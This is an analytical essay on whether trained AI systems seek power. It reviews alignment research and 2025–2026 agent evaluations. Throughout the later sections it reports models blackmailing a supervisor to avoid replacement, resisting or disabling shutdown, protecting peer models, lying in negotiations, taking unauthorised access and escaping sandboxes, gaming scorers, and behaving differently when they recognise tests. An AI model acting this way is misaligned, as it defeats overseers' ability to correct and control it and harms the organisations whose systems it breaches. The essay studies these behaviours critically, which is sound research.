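In a 2023 essay, "AI is easy to control", Belrose and Pope argued that a network can easily learn human values and connect them to its decisions, so as models grow more capable, developers would get an aligned one before one that could destroy civilisation by itself. Steven Byrnes, who was much more pessimistic, wrote in a reply, *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, that the essay put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent. A commenter on the reply shared the essay's optimism about models not much smarter than the smartest humans, but couldn't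 tell whether the essay was also about systems far beyond that.

Other critics distinguished knowing from caring. One pointed out that the essay's examples were about judging actions morally, which a model could do without caring about the judgment. Another imagined a model that learned in pretraining that its overseers have a thumbs-up button. If happy overseers and button presses always go together in training, a model that understands both could come to care about either, and neither goal is clearly simpler. So human text may make the intended goal easier to learn than it was for the CoinRun agent, but it doesn't ensure that the model learns that goal.

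The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, made a related argument from how people were building agents in 2023. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to plan and act, and stores its goal in ordinary language. We can read the goal and predict the agent's behaviour much as we predict a person's, from its apparent beliefs and desires. They argued that this eases the problems of choosing the wrong reward, goal misgeneralization and systems nobody can interpret. They thought the rise of such agents should cut our estimate of the risk of a misalignment catastrophe, given human-level AI, by about a factor of ten.

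This works only if the model pursues the written goal. An agent told to "book the cheapest flight" might do exactly that, or its network might add aims that nobody wrote down. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks, so more of what determines an agent's behavior may be in the network, where we can't read it.

### The characters in a text predictor

To continue a story well, a model has to keep track of what the people in it want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give an example from a Claude model that had only been pretrained. They supplied an opening in which Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has been after the same job for months. In the model's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference.

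Marks and his co-authors work at Anthropic, and they credit the basic idea to earlier writers. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, the character that answers users. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would answer the request that way. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

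In its strictest form, this view treats training as updating probabilities on evidence. Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious rather than honest start at 1:99, and that a malicious character would slip a security flaw into requested code half the time, while an honest one would do so once in a hundred times. A training example with an unrequested flaw then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, to about 1:2, and a second example raises them to about 25:1. If the user asks for flawed code, both characters would supply it, so the odds don't change. This matches the contrast between insecure code that nobody requested and the same code written for a class. Marks and colleagues consider the strict form somewhat too strong for the evidence, but they think the looser version predicts well.

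Some of the evidence comes from training models on descriptions of behaviour. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Other evidence comes from human-like behaviour that no developer would reward. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, refers to "our ancestors", and a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

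Lu and colleagues found a direction in a model's internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction already exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. In GPT-4o, the internal feature that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

A coin-toss experiment is harder to explain if a model only simulates separate characters. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks, a probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the message from just before the result. It made the coin land on the probability problem 88 per cent of the time and on the poisoning 1 per cent. The model from which Anthropic had trained it gave roughly even odds over many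 versions of the test. So post-training had changed what the network wrote even when it was writing as the user rather than the Assistant. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters, or that the network itself may have acquired preferences.

They leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. At one extreme, the network is a neutral simulator and only its characters have goals. At the other, it has alien goals and plays the Assistant for its own reasons. In between, if developers reward a system for keeping users engaged, the network might learn to switch to whichever character keeps a given user talking, even if no character has that aim. Knowing every character's goals would then not reveal what the system was pursuing.

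Even if the Assistant character accounts for all of a model's behaviour, a human-like character can want power. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Ordinary human misconduct like this is easier to foresee and test for than a drive unlike any human one, but it is common in human text.

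### Changing what models read about AI

Human text also contains a great deal about AI systems that turn on their makers. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to conceal its interest in making paperclips. Its training probably never rewarded that goal, but paperclips are a standard example in writing about AI takeover.

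In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects behaviour by altering it and training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds, about 9 per cent of the pretraining documents. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One of these models was given documents in which AI systems behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and the other was given documents in which they behaved well, with explanations of why.

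The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The researchers designed the bad answers to be useful for many different goals, for instance by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, so the test is close to the subject of the power-seeking theorems. They based 2,671 questions on articles and similar sources and wrote artificial documents about the same scenarios. They wrote no documents for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. All the models later went through the same training, first on example conversations and then on comparisons between answers.

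The table gives the percentage of bad answers from models told that they were an AI.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Article questions, before later training | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 44.7 | 39.6 | 41.0 | 38.8 |
| Mostly removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 31.4 | 25.7 |
| Bad examples added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 | 19.1 |
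| Good examples added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 12.4 | 9.6 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, and it worked on the textbook questions too. On the article questions, the gap between the model with good examples and the ordinary one was 35.5 points before later training and 28.6 points afterwards, so about four fifths of it remained.

The evidence that ordinary text about AI does harm is weaker. A model guessing at random would choose the bad answer half the time, so the 44.7 per cent in the first row may partly reflect a small model's confusion. In another version of the experiment, Tice and colleagues saved the bad examples for the end of pretraining, and the rate of bad answers to the article questions rose to 73.5 per cent, which is too high to be explained by guessing. After later training, the rate fell to 47.5 per cent, still 6.5 points above the ordinary model's.

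The third row is stranger, because the model that had read bad examples throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. Descriptions of bad AI behaviour made the finished assistant worse only when they came late, though Marks and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that such descriptions make it worse.

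The good examples were also quite similar to the test. Tice and colleagues tried fiction instead, including *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten with a steadfast AI companion, which reduced bad answers much less. The artificial documents with good examples lowered the models' scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy on personality tests, but later training removed most of the effects of pretraining on such traits. So pretraining on good examples may have taught the models what an AI should do in a certain kind of dilemma without giving them a generally good character. This pretraining also didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

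Cost also limited the study to one training run per condition and to small models. These models could not carry out long tasks, so nobody knows whether those that chose well when answering questions would also have acted well. An open model of similar size, OLMo-3 7B, chose the bad answer to the article questions 13.6 per cent of the time without training on any of these documents. Its developers used different data and more elaborate training, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that good examples in pretraining are not the only way to get a low score.

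### What models say they prefer

Tice and colleagues changed the text and measured the effect, whereas Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested the preferences of 23 existing models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each model pairs of events, in both orders, and made it choose one from each pair.

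To summarise the choices, they gave every event x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two events differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 84 per cent of the time. The closer these predictions come to the actual choices, the more coherent the preferences are.

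Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. Preferences also became more alike as models improved, even across companies. Mazeika and colleagues attribute this to overlapping pretraining data, which would make it an effect of the human-data prior. But companies also give their assistants similar feedback training, and comparing existing models can't separate the two causes.

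They also scored the events by how much power each would give an AI. Most models moderately favoured events that gave them power without coercion, and this did not change with capability. More capable models tended to have a stronger preference against power that depended on physical force, though there were exceptions. Many people would describe their own preferences in roughly the same way, and this pattern is quite different from favouring power of every kind. But the models still favoured some power after feedback training.

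More worryingly, when the researchers described futures in which a model's preference between two events had reversed, larger models were more opposed to the more drastic reversals. This looks like Bostrom's goal-content integrity, the wish to keep one's own values, but it could also be ordinary good judgment, and the measure can't distinguish the two. If a model prefers a cure for a disease to a war, a future in which it prefers the war is worse by almost anyone's standards, and the further apart the two events are in value, the worse that future is. A fairer test would use reversals that a thoughtful person would accept, such as losing a bias.

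The forced choice is also open to criticism, because models had to answer "A" or "B" and had no option for indifference. If a model always picks the first option, averaging over the two orders gives 50 per cent, which the method counts as indifference. Smaller models may therefore look less coherent partly because they handle the format badly.

The models also only stated their preferences. Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the models stuck to them in open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time, but they gave up nothing by naming a painting. A model simulating a character with settled opinions would pass the same tests, so these tests can't show whether the network has values of its own or, as in the persona selection model, plays a character who does.

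### Predicting people and sharing their goals

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that learning to predict people does not make a system want what people want. The distinction is sound, since a detective can learn to predict a burglar without wanting to steal. On their view, a chatbot's friendly character is evidence of what the network can imitate, but it tells us little about what the network would pursue if it became far more capable.

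The essay "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" (2025), from the AI company Mechanize, replies that a theory like this is very hard to test. If a model behaves badly, the theory seems confirmed, and if it behaves well, a pessimist can call it acting.

That complaint is fair if pessimists accept no observation as evidence against them, but some observations do bear on the question. A network with strong goals of its own should sometimes pursue them when it isn't playing the Assistant. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, and it produced lines of data from a programming notebook, as if the request were part of a file. They say that models usually behave this way outside conversations, much as they did before post-training, which is evidence against a hidden agent with a consistent agenda. The coin-toss result points the other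 way, but the preference it revealed was the Assistant's own dislike of poisoning people.

We can't infer much from either result about a system trained much harder to achieve outcomes. Training on prediction alone does little to make a network prefer one state of the world to another, because the network scores well by matching the text. Reinforcement learning rewards outcomes, and networks that learned chess and Go this way, with no human games to imitate, became superhuman at pursuing a win. Goal-directed behaviour can therefore come from rewards alone. For a language model, the important question is whether training builds that behaviour anew or uses the characters the model has already learned from human text.

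Marks and colleagues expect post-training mostly to reuse the characters a network has learned from text, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones for wings, flippers and hands. Those characters already have goals and make plans, so adjusting one of them is probably the easiest way for the network to do well. The researchers concede that much more post-training could build new goal-directed behaviour, especially in settings unlike anything in human text, such as running hundreds of factories directly. Their impression was that the persona model's predictions got no worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they offer no measurement. The experiment by Tice and colleagues can't supply one, because their later training included no reinforcement learning.

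### Selection among motives

In December 2025, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published the behavioral selection model, a framework that can include both the prior and the rewards. It treats a trained network as the outcome of a competition between cognitive patterns, which are pieces of processing that can drive behaviour. A pattern that causes well-rewarded actions tends to gain influence, so we can ask which patterns would most increase their own influence over the finished model through the actions they cause in training.

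Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motives that would do about equally well:

- fitness-seekers, which want reward, or influence over the deployed model, for its own sake
- schemers, which want that influence as a means to some long-term goal
- kludges, which are bundles of narrower aims, such as flattering the user or writing in the answers to known tests

Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges would all cheat on a badly designed task if cheating earned more reward, so reward alone can't determine which one training produces. That also depends on other tendencies of the training process, which Redwood Research calls implicit priors. One is simplicity, which may favour a single goal that applies everywhere over a kludge. Another is that unused reasoning may disappear, so a schemer whose extra reasoning never changes its behaviour in training may become a fitness-seeker.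 The human-data prior is another implicit prior. If pretraining makes an honest, helpful character readily available, and honesty doesn't reduce reward, that character may be as likely to emerge as the other three.

The families differ in how they behave after training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that a kludge tuned to the training tasks is unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently, while a schemer may try to disable oversight once it has the chance. According to the post, a serious omission from the framework is that a system might change its motives by reflecting on them, which "might be the dominant cause of AI motivations". The post also predicts that systems that share memories and communicate will influence one another's motives after deployment, as human cultures do. The framework therefore predicts the results of training better than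 what happens later.

### Toy example: from 1 per cent to a majority

Suppose a model behaves honestly 99 per cent of the time and cheats the other 1 per cent. Cheating earns slightly more reward, so each training step multiplies the odds of cheating by 1.01. After t steps, those odds are 1.01ᵗ/99.

| Training step | Share of cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 2.7% |
| 300 | 16.7% |
| 462 | 50.0% |
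| 700 | 91.5% |
| 924 | 99.0% |

If cheating starts at 1 per cent, it overtakes honesty at step 462. A much stronger prior against cheating only delays this, to step 1,389 if cheating starts at one in a million. With the 1 per cent start, an advantage of a thousandth of a per cent at each step would be enough for cheating to overtake honesty within half a million steps, fewer than Carlsmith expects in a very large training run. If the two patterns earn the same reward, the odds stay at 99 to 1 in favour of honesty however long training lasts.

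The example exaggerates how easily a rare pattern spreads, because it assumes that cheating gains at the same rate however rarely the model tries it. In the simplest gradient methods, a model learns about a pattern mainly by using it. For two patterns in the kind of mixture that Barzdukas and colleagues analysed, the logarithm of the odds changes at a rate proportional to

2w(1 − w) × the difference in reward

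where w is the share of the better-paid pattern. A pattern at 1 per cent therefore gains at about a twenty-fifth of the speed of one at 50 per cent. With the same step size as in the table, cheating would need about 5,400 steps to overtake honesty. From one in a million it would need about 50 million, which is longer than most training runs could plausibly last. Here the prior is much more than a head start, since a pattern that human text makes rare enough may never appear often enough for rewards to strengthen it.

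More reinforcement learning is therefore most likely to weaken the prior where bad behaviour is rewarded and the model already tries it occasionally, as with cheating on faulty coding tests. Seizing control of a laboratory's computers would be far rarer in training, but a model could still learn a broader motive from many small rewarded acts, such as gaining access it didn't need. When correct answers are rewarded and cheating is hard, training may even select against bad behaviour, as it seemed to in OLMo-3-7B-Think.

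Developers can also change the difference in reward by repairing tests or penalising cheating they detect. Redwood Research warns that this can backfire. A model that openly seeks reward is fairly easy to notice, but if developers train against every visible sign of reward-seeking, training may end up favouring patterns that give up some reward to avoid attention. Developers could keep some of their best checks out of training. But if those checks keep revealing problems, a company racing its competitors has to choose between releasing a model it knows is misaligned, training against the warning signs, and falling behind.

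## How trained agents behave on ordinary tasks, 2025–2026

By 2025, language models could work as agents on multi-step tasks, using email, files and software. Researchers could therefore give an agent an everyday goal and watch whether it also tried to avoid shutdown or gain unauthorised access. These agents were trained on human text and with designed rewards, so their behaviour helps show whether the goals developers actually produce favour power, even if those goals are not a random sample.

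### Blackmail to avoid replacement

The best-known test comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in 2025. In one version, Claude 4 had access to fictional company emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 pm. As Thorstad recounts, the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

The researchers ran scenarios of this kind on 16 models. They varied whether the company planned to replace the model, and whether the company's plans conflicted with a goal in the model's instructions. In the most informative version, the model had no explicit goal for the plans to conflict with, and the emails described a replacement that would have the same priorities and perform better. Most models still resorted to blackmail.

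Russell's coffee robot resists shutdown because nobody else will fetch the coffee. In this experiment, the successor would do the same work better, so a model whose only goal was the work had no reason to resist replacement. Some models doubted the description of the successor, in which case blackmail could still have been a way to get the work done. Others reasoned that they had been good for the company, so removing them must be bad, or simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. The researchers suspected a mixture of causes, including faulty reasoning and models thinking they might be in a test.

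The usual criticism is that the scenario is contrived. The model learns about its removal and the secret from the same small set of emails, with a deadline a few hours away. Fictional characters who find a compromising secret at such a moment usually use it, and a model trained to continue human text may follow that pattern. If so, the behaviour comes from the human-data prior and would be less common if the emails read less like a story.

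This is a good reason not to treat the blackmail rates as forecasts. It is less reassuring about what training had achieved, since these models had all been trained to be helpful and harmless, and explicit instructions against such conduct did not reliably stop it. Real situations can also sometimes resemble fiction.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test. It gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and the models ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, they saw a warning that running the command again would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

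This is close to Russell's coffee robot, except that the shutdown is certain. To comply, the agent has to prioritize allowing the shutdown over finishing the task, and instructions that mention only the maths problems give it no reason to do so.

When Palisade's researchers told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3. Grok 4 resisted much more often, and published accounts differ on how much the strictest wording reduced its resistance. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Palisade thought that unclear instructions "can't be the whole explanation".

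Researchers at Google DeepMind thought that unclear instructions explained the behaviour well. They built a similar environment and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted any action other than immediately running the command as a failure to comply, even saving finished answers.

| Version of the test | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
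| Told to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| As above, and told that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The clearer instructions also worked in all 500 runs with o3 and all 500 with its smaller relative, o4-mini. Together, these runs put the failure rate below about 0.3 per cent, though only for this environment and wording.

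The last row is relevant to the 2019 debate. LeCun said that a coffee robot's interest in survival would end once it had delivered the coffee, and Gemini stopped resisting once it had finished the maths. This behaviour fits a goal that comes from the instructions better than it fits a desire to survive for its own sake.

But the experiment doesn't refute Russell, whose robot's only goal was also to finish its task. The clearer instructions may have worked by outweighing the model's reason to resist, without removing it. The experiment is evidence against a strong drive that a model carries from one task to the next. This matters in practice because a user who sets the goal in a prompt can set limits in the same prompt.

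However, those limits have to cover the right actions, and an instruction to accept shutdown doesn't cover using a password that the agent finds. Designers could ask more generally that an agent stay within the access it has been given. A language model can understand that request, unlike the CoinRun agent, but it might not comply if that means failing the task.

Thorstad urges caution about Palisade's results because the resistance caused no significant harm, the evidence came from one study of one task, and most of the problem came from Grok 4. He suggests that the results for the other twelve models might even count against widespread resistance. That is fair for the runs with an instruction to allow shutdown, but too generous for the runs without one, in which o3 and GPT-5 also resisted about nine times in ten.

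Reinforcement learning might explain why more capable models resist more, since it rewards them for finishing tasks. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines this by comparing models trained by reinforcement learning with models trained on human feedback. Any comparison between finished models is limited, because the models also differ in size, data and ability. Alparslan and colleagues avoided this problem by following one model through its training, and its rate of power-seeking answers was lower at the end than at the start.

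### Emphasis on goals, and loyalty to other models

The wording of the task also affected models' behavior in later work. Fortune (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which prompts stressed how important it was for the model to achieve its goal. Without such language, the risk that the model would scheme or sabotage to preserve itself fell to almost nothing. The researchers also found that companies almost never use this language in their prompts.

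This is some of the best evidence about normal use, because it compares the prompts in safety tests with those customers write. It also fits the useful-goals reply. An agent that puts more weight on its goal will give up more to protect its chance of achieving it, so a prompt that stresses the goal should make resistance more likely. But prompts may change. A firm that wants an agent to work unattended for a week might well tell it not to give up, and developers can train an agent to be just as persistent without any such prompt.

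Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found a different kind of resistance in newer models when they tested for peer preservation, their term for a model protecting another AI model from shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had a history of positive interactions with the other model. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that their prompts did not stress the importance of completing a goal.

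Instrumental convergence explains this less easily than it explains the maths test, because another model's survival helps an agent only if the agent needs that model for something. A person deciding whether to protect a colleague would care how well they had got along, and human text contains many stories in which loyalty matters more than orders. So the human-data prior, which optimists expected to make models safer, may be producing resistance to shutdown here. The high rate shows that the effect was reliable in that scenario, but not how often a model doing real work would encounter another model facing shutdown.

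### Access that nobody had granted

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to examine the agents' behaviour and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing the answers.

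The agents had a reason to take access that nobody had granted, because it might help them do well on a test. That reason did not require a strange goal, since a passing score is about as close as a goal can get to what reinforcement learning rewards. This supports the reply to step 2 of the objection more strongly than the keys and shields of the small game agents do, because the access belonged to a real company.

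However, the incident does not show whether the agents valued a high score for its own sake or had learned to finish whatever task they were given. It is also not evidence that they wanted control over people, or access unrelated to the score.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible as set, which greatly increased the incentive to take extra access. The flight-booking agent had little to gain from extra resources, but an agent with an impossible task can gain the whole reward from access that makes success certain. It has a reason to take that access if the penalty is smaller than the reward. Developers may therefore see more of this behaviour when they accidentally set impossible tasks.

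Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. In other cases, it used URL shorteners to get around the limits of its page-fetching tool. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and considers them much less severe than its earlier security incidents.

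These cases illustrate how an everyday goal can make a little extra access useful. An agent that needs a document gains from reaching it, whether or not its reward includes anything about access. Getting round a limit on a web tool is still far less serious than disempowering humanity.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a more systematic test. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). Most tasks could be solved only by escaping it. The table shows how often each model used credentials or files outside the sandbox.

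| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rate fell by a factor of more than twelve in the roughly five months between the release of Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Lack of skill probably doesn't explain the drop, because Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. Most of the scenarios offered almost no chance of success by permitted means, yet the newest model usually accepted failure.

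That is good evidence for step 3 of the objection. The same company can train models that differ enormously in how readily they take forbidden access, while the number of possible goals that would favour taking it stays the same. The 0.2-percentage-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 means little, since it amounts to about four scenarios. If Anthropic trained its newer models on similar scenarios, the improvement may also be smaller in situations that look different. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says more broadly that this model is much less likely than recent ones to act outside its boundaries, but acknowledges that the testing still has limits.

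### From test results to normal use

How often agents misbehave in normal use depends partly on how often their work gives them the opportunity, so the 3.1 per cent rate in these scenarios is not the rate to expect in ordinary jobs. If one job in 10,000 offered forbidden access and could not be done without it, and the model behaved as it did in the test, it would take the access about three times in every million jobs. For Mythos 5, the figure would be 39 in a million. If such opportunities came up in one job in a hundred, both figures would be a hundred times higher.

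The same problem affects the largest search for real incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for more. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

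Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is fewer than one in a hundred million, but in most of those transcripts the model probably had no chance to attempt a comparable break-in. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. That rate is about 2,500 times the first, although the behaviour is the same.

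Neither figure describes customers' use. The transcripts came largely from tests and training, and in all four incidents Claude was working on a hacking exercise without the safeguards on released models. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a configuration error. A model that believed this could break into a real system while thinking the system was part of the exercise. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence of a willingness to break rules than they first appear. But the search was for incidents of similar severity, so it provides little evidence about smaller breaches, such as getting round a fee.

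### What a "low" risk rating covers

Anthropic also rates each new model's overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 cited an assessment of "very low" risk for an earlier model, Fable 5, and reported no new concerning properties. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating to "low" because the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. The rating was still "low" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 three weeks later, and remained so for Mythos 5.2 in November.

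These ratings estimate risk, not the strength of a model's desire for power. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. A model could take forbidden access fairly often and still be rated "low" if it were bad at hiding what it did. The rating may also rise because a model has become better at concealment, even if its motives are unchanged.

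Anthropic has an interest in the result, but outsiders have also examined it. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the commentator thezvi, METR questioned the risk report's method but affirmed that the risk was low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the latest system card, thezvi tentatively agreed with the rating too. He worried, however, that because Anthropic argues from what has changed since the previous model, it could dismiss each small increase in risk and rely on an old argument for too long. Ten releases that each raised the risk by a fifth would multiply it by about six, even if no single increase looked alarming.

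Another problem with the tests behind the ratings is that models increasingly recognise them. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), it was judged to have done so in 43 per cent of the behavioural audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

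Suppose Mythos 5.2 noticed the test in 43 per cent of the sandbox scenarios, regardless of how tempting they were, and always behaved well when it noticed. The observed misbehaviour rate of 3.1 per cent would then come entirely from the other 57 per cent of scenarios, so the rate without awareness would be roughly 3.1/0.57, or 5.4 per cent. For the true rate to be as high as Mythos 5's 39 per cent, awareness would have to prevent about 92 per cent of the misbehaviour that would otherwise occur.

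Awareness at the level found in the audit would not explain away most of the improvement. But the sandbox scenarios were a different test, and a model may be most suspicious when a forbidden password is within easy reach. If so, the 43 per cent figure does not usefully limit how much of the improvement awareness could explain.

Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour worse. In a third of the non-compliant runs of the original version of the DeepMind shutdown experiment, Gemini's reasoning included doubts about whether the warning was part of the real challenge. Without those doubts, it might have accepted the shutdown. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect for Mythos 5.2.
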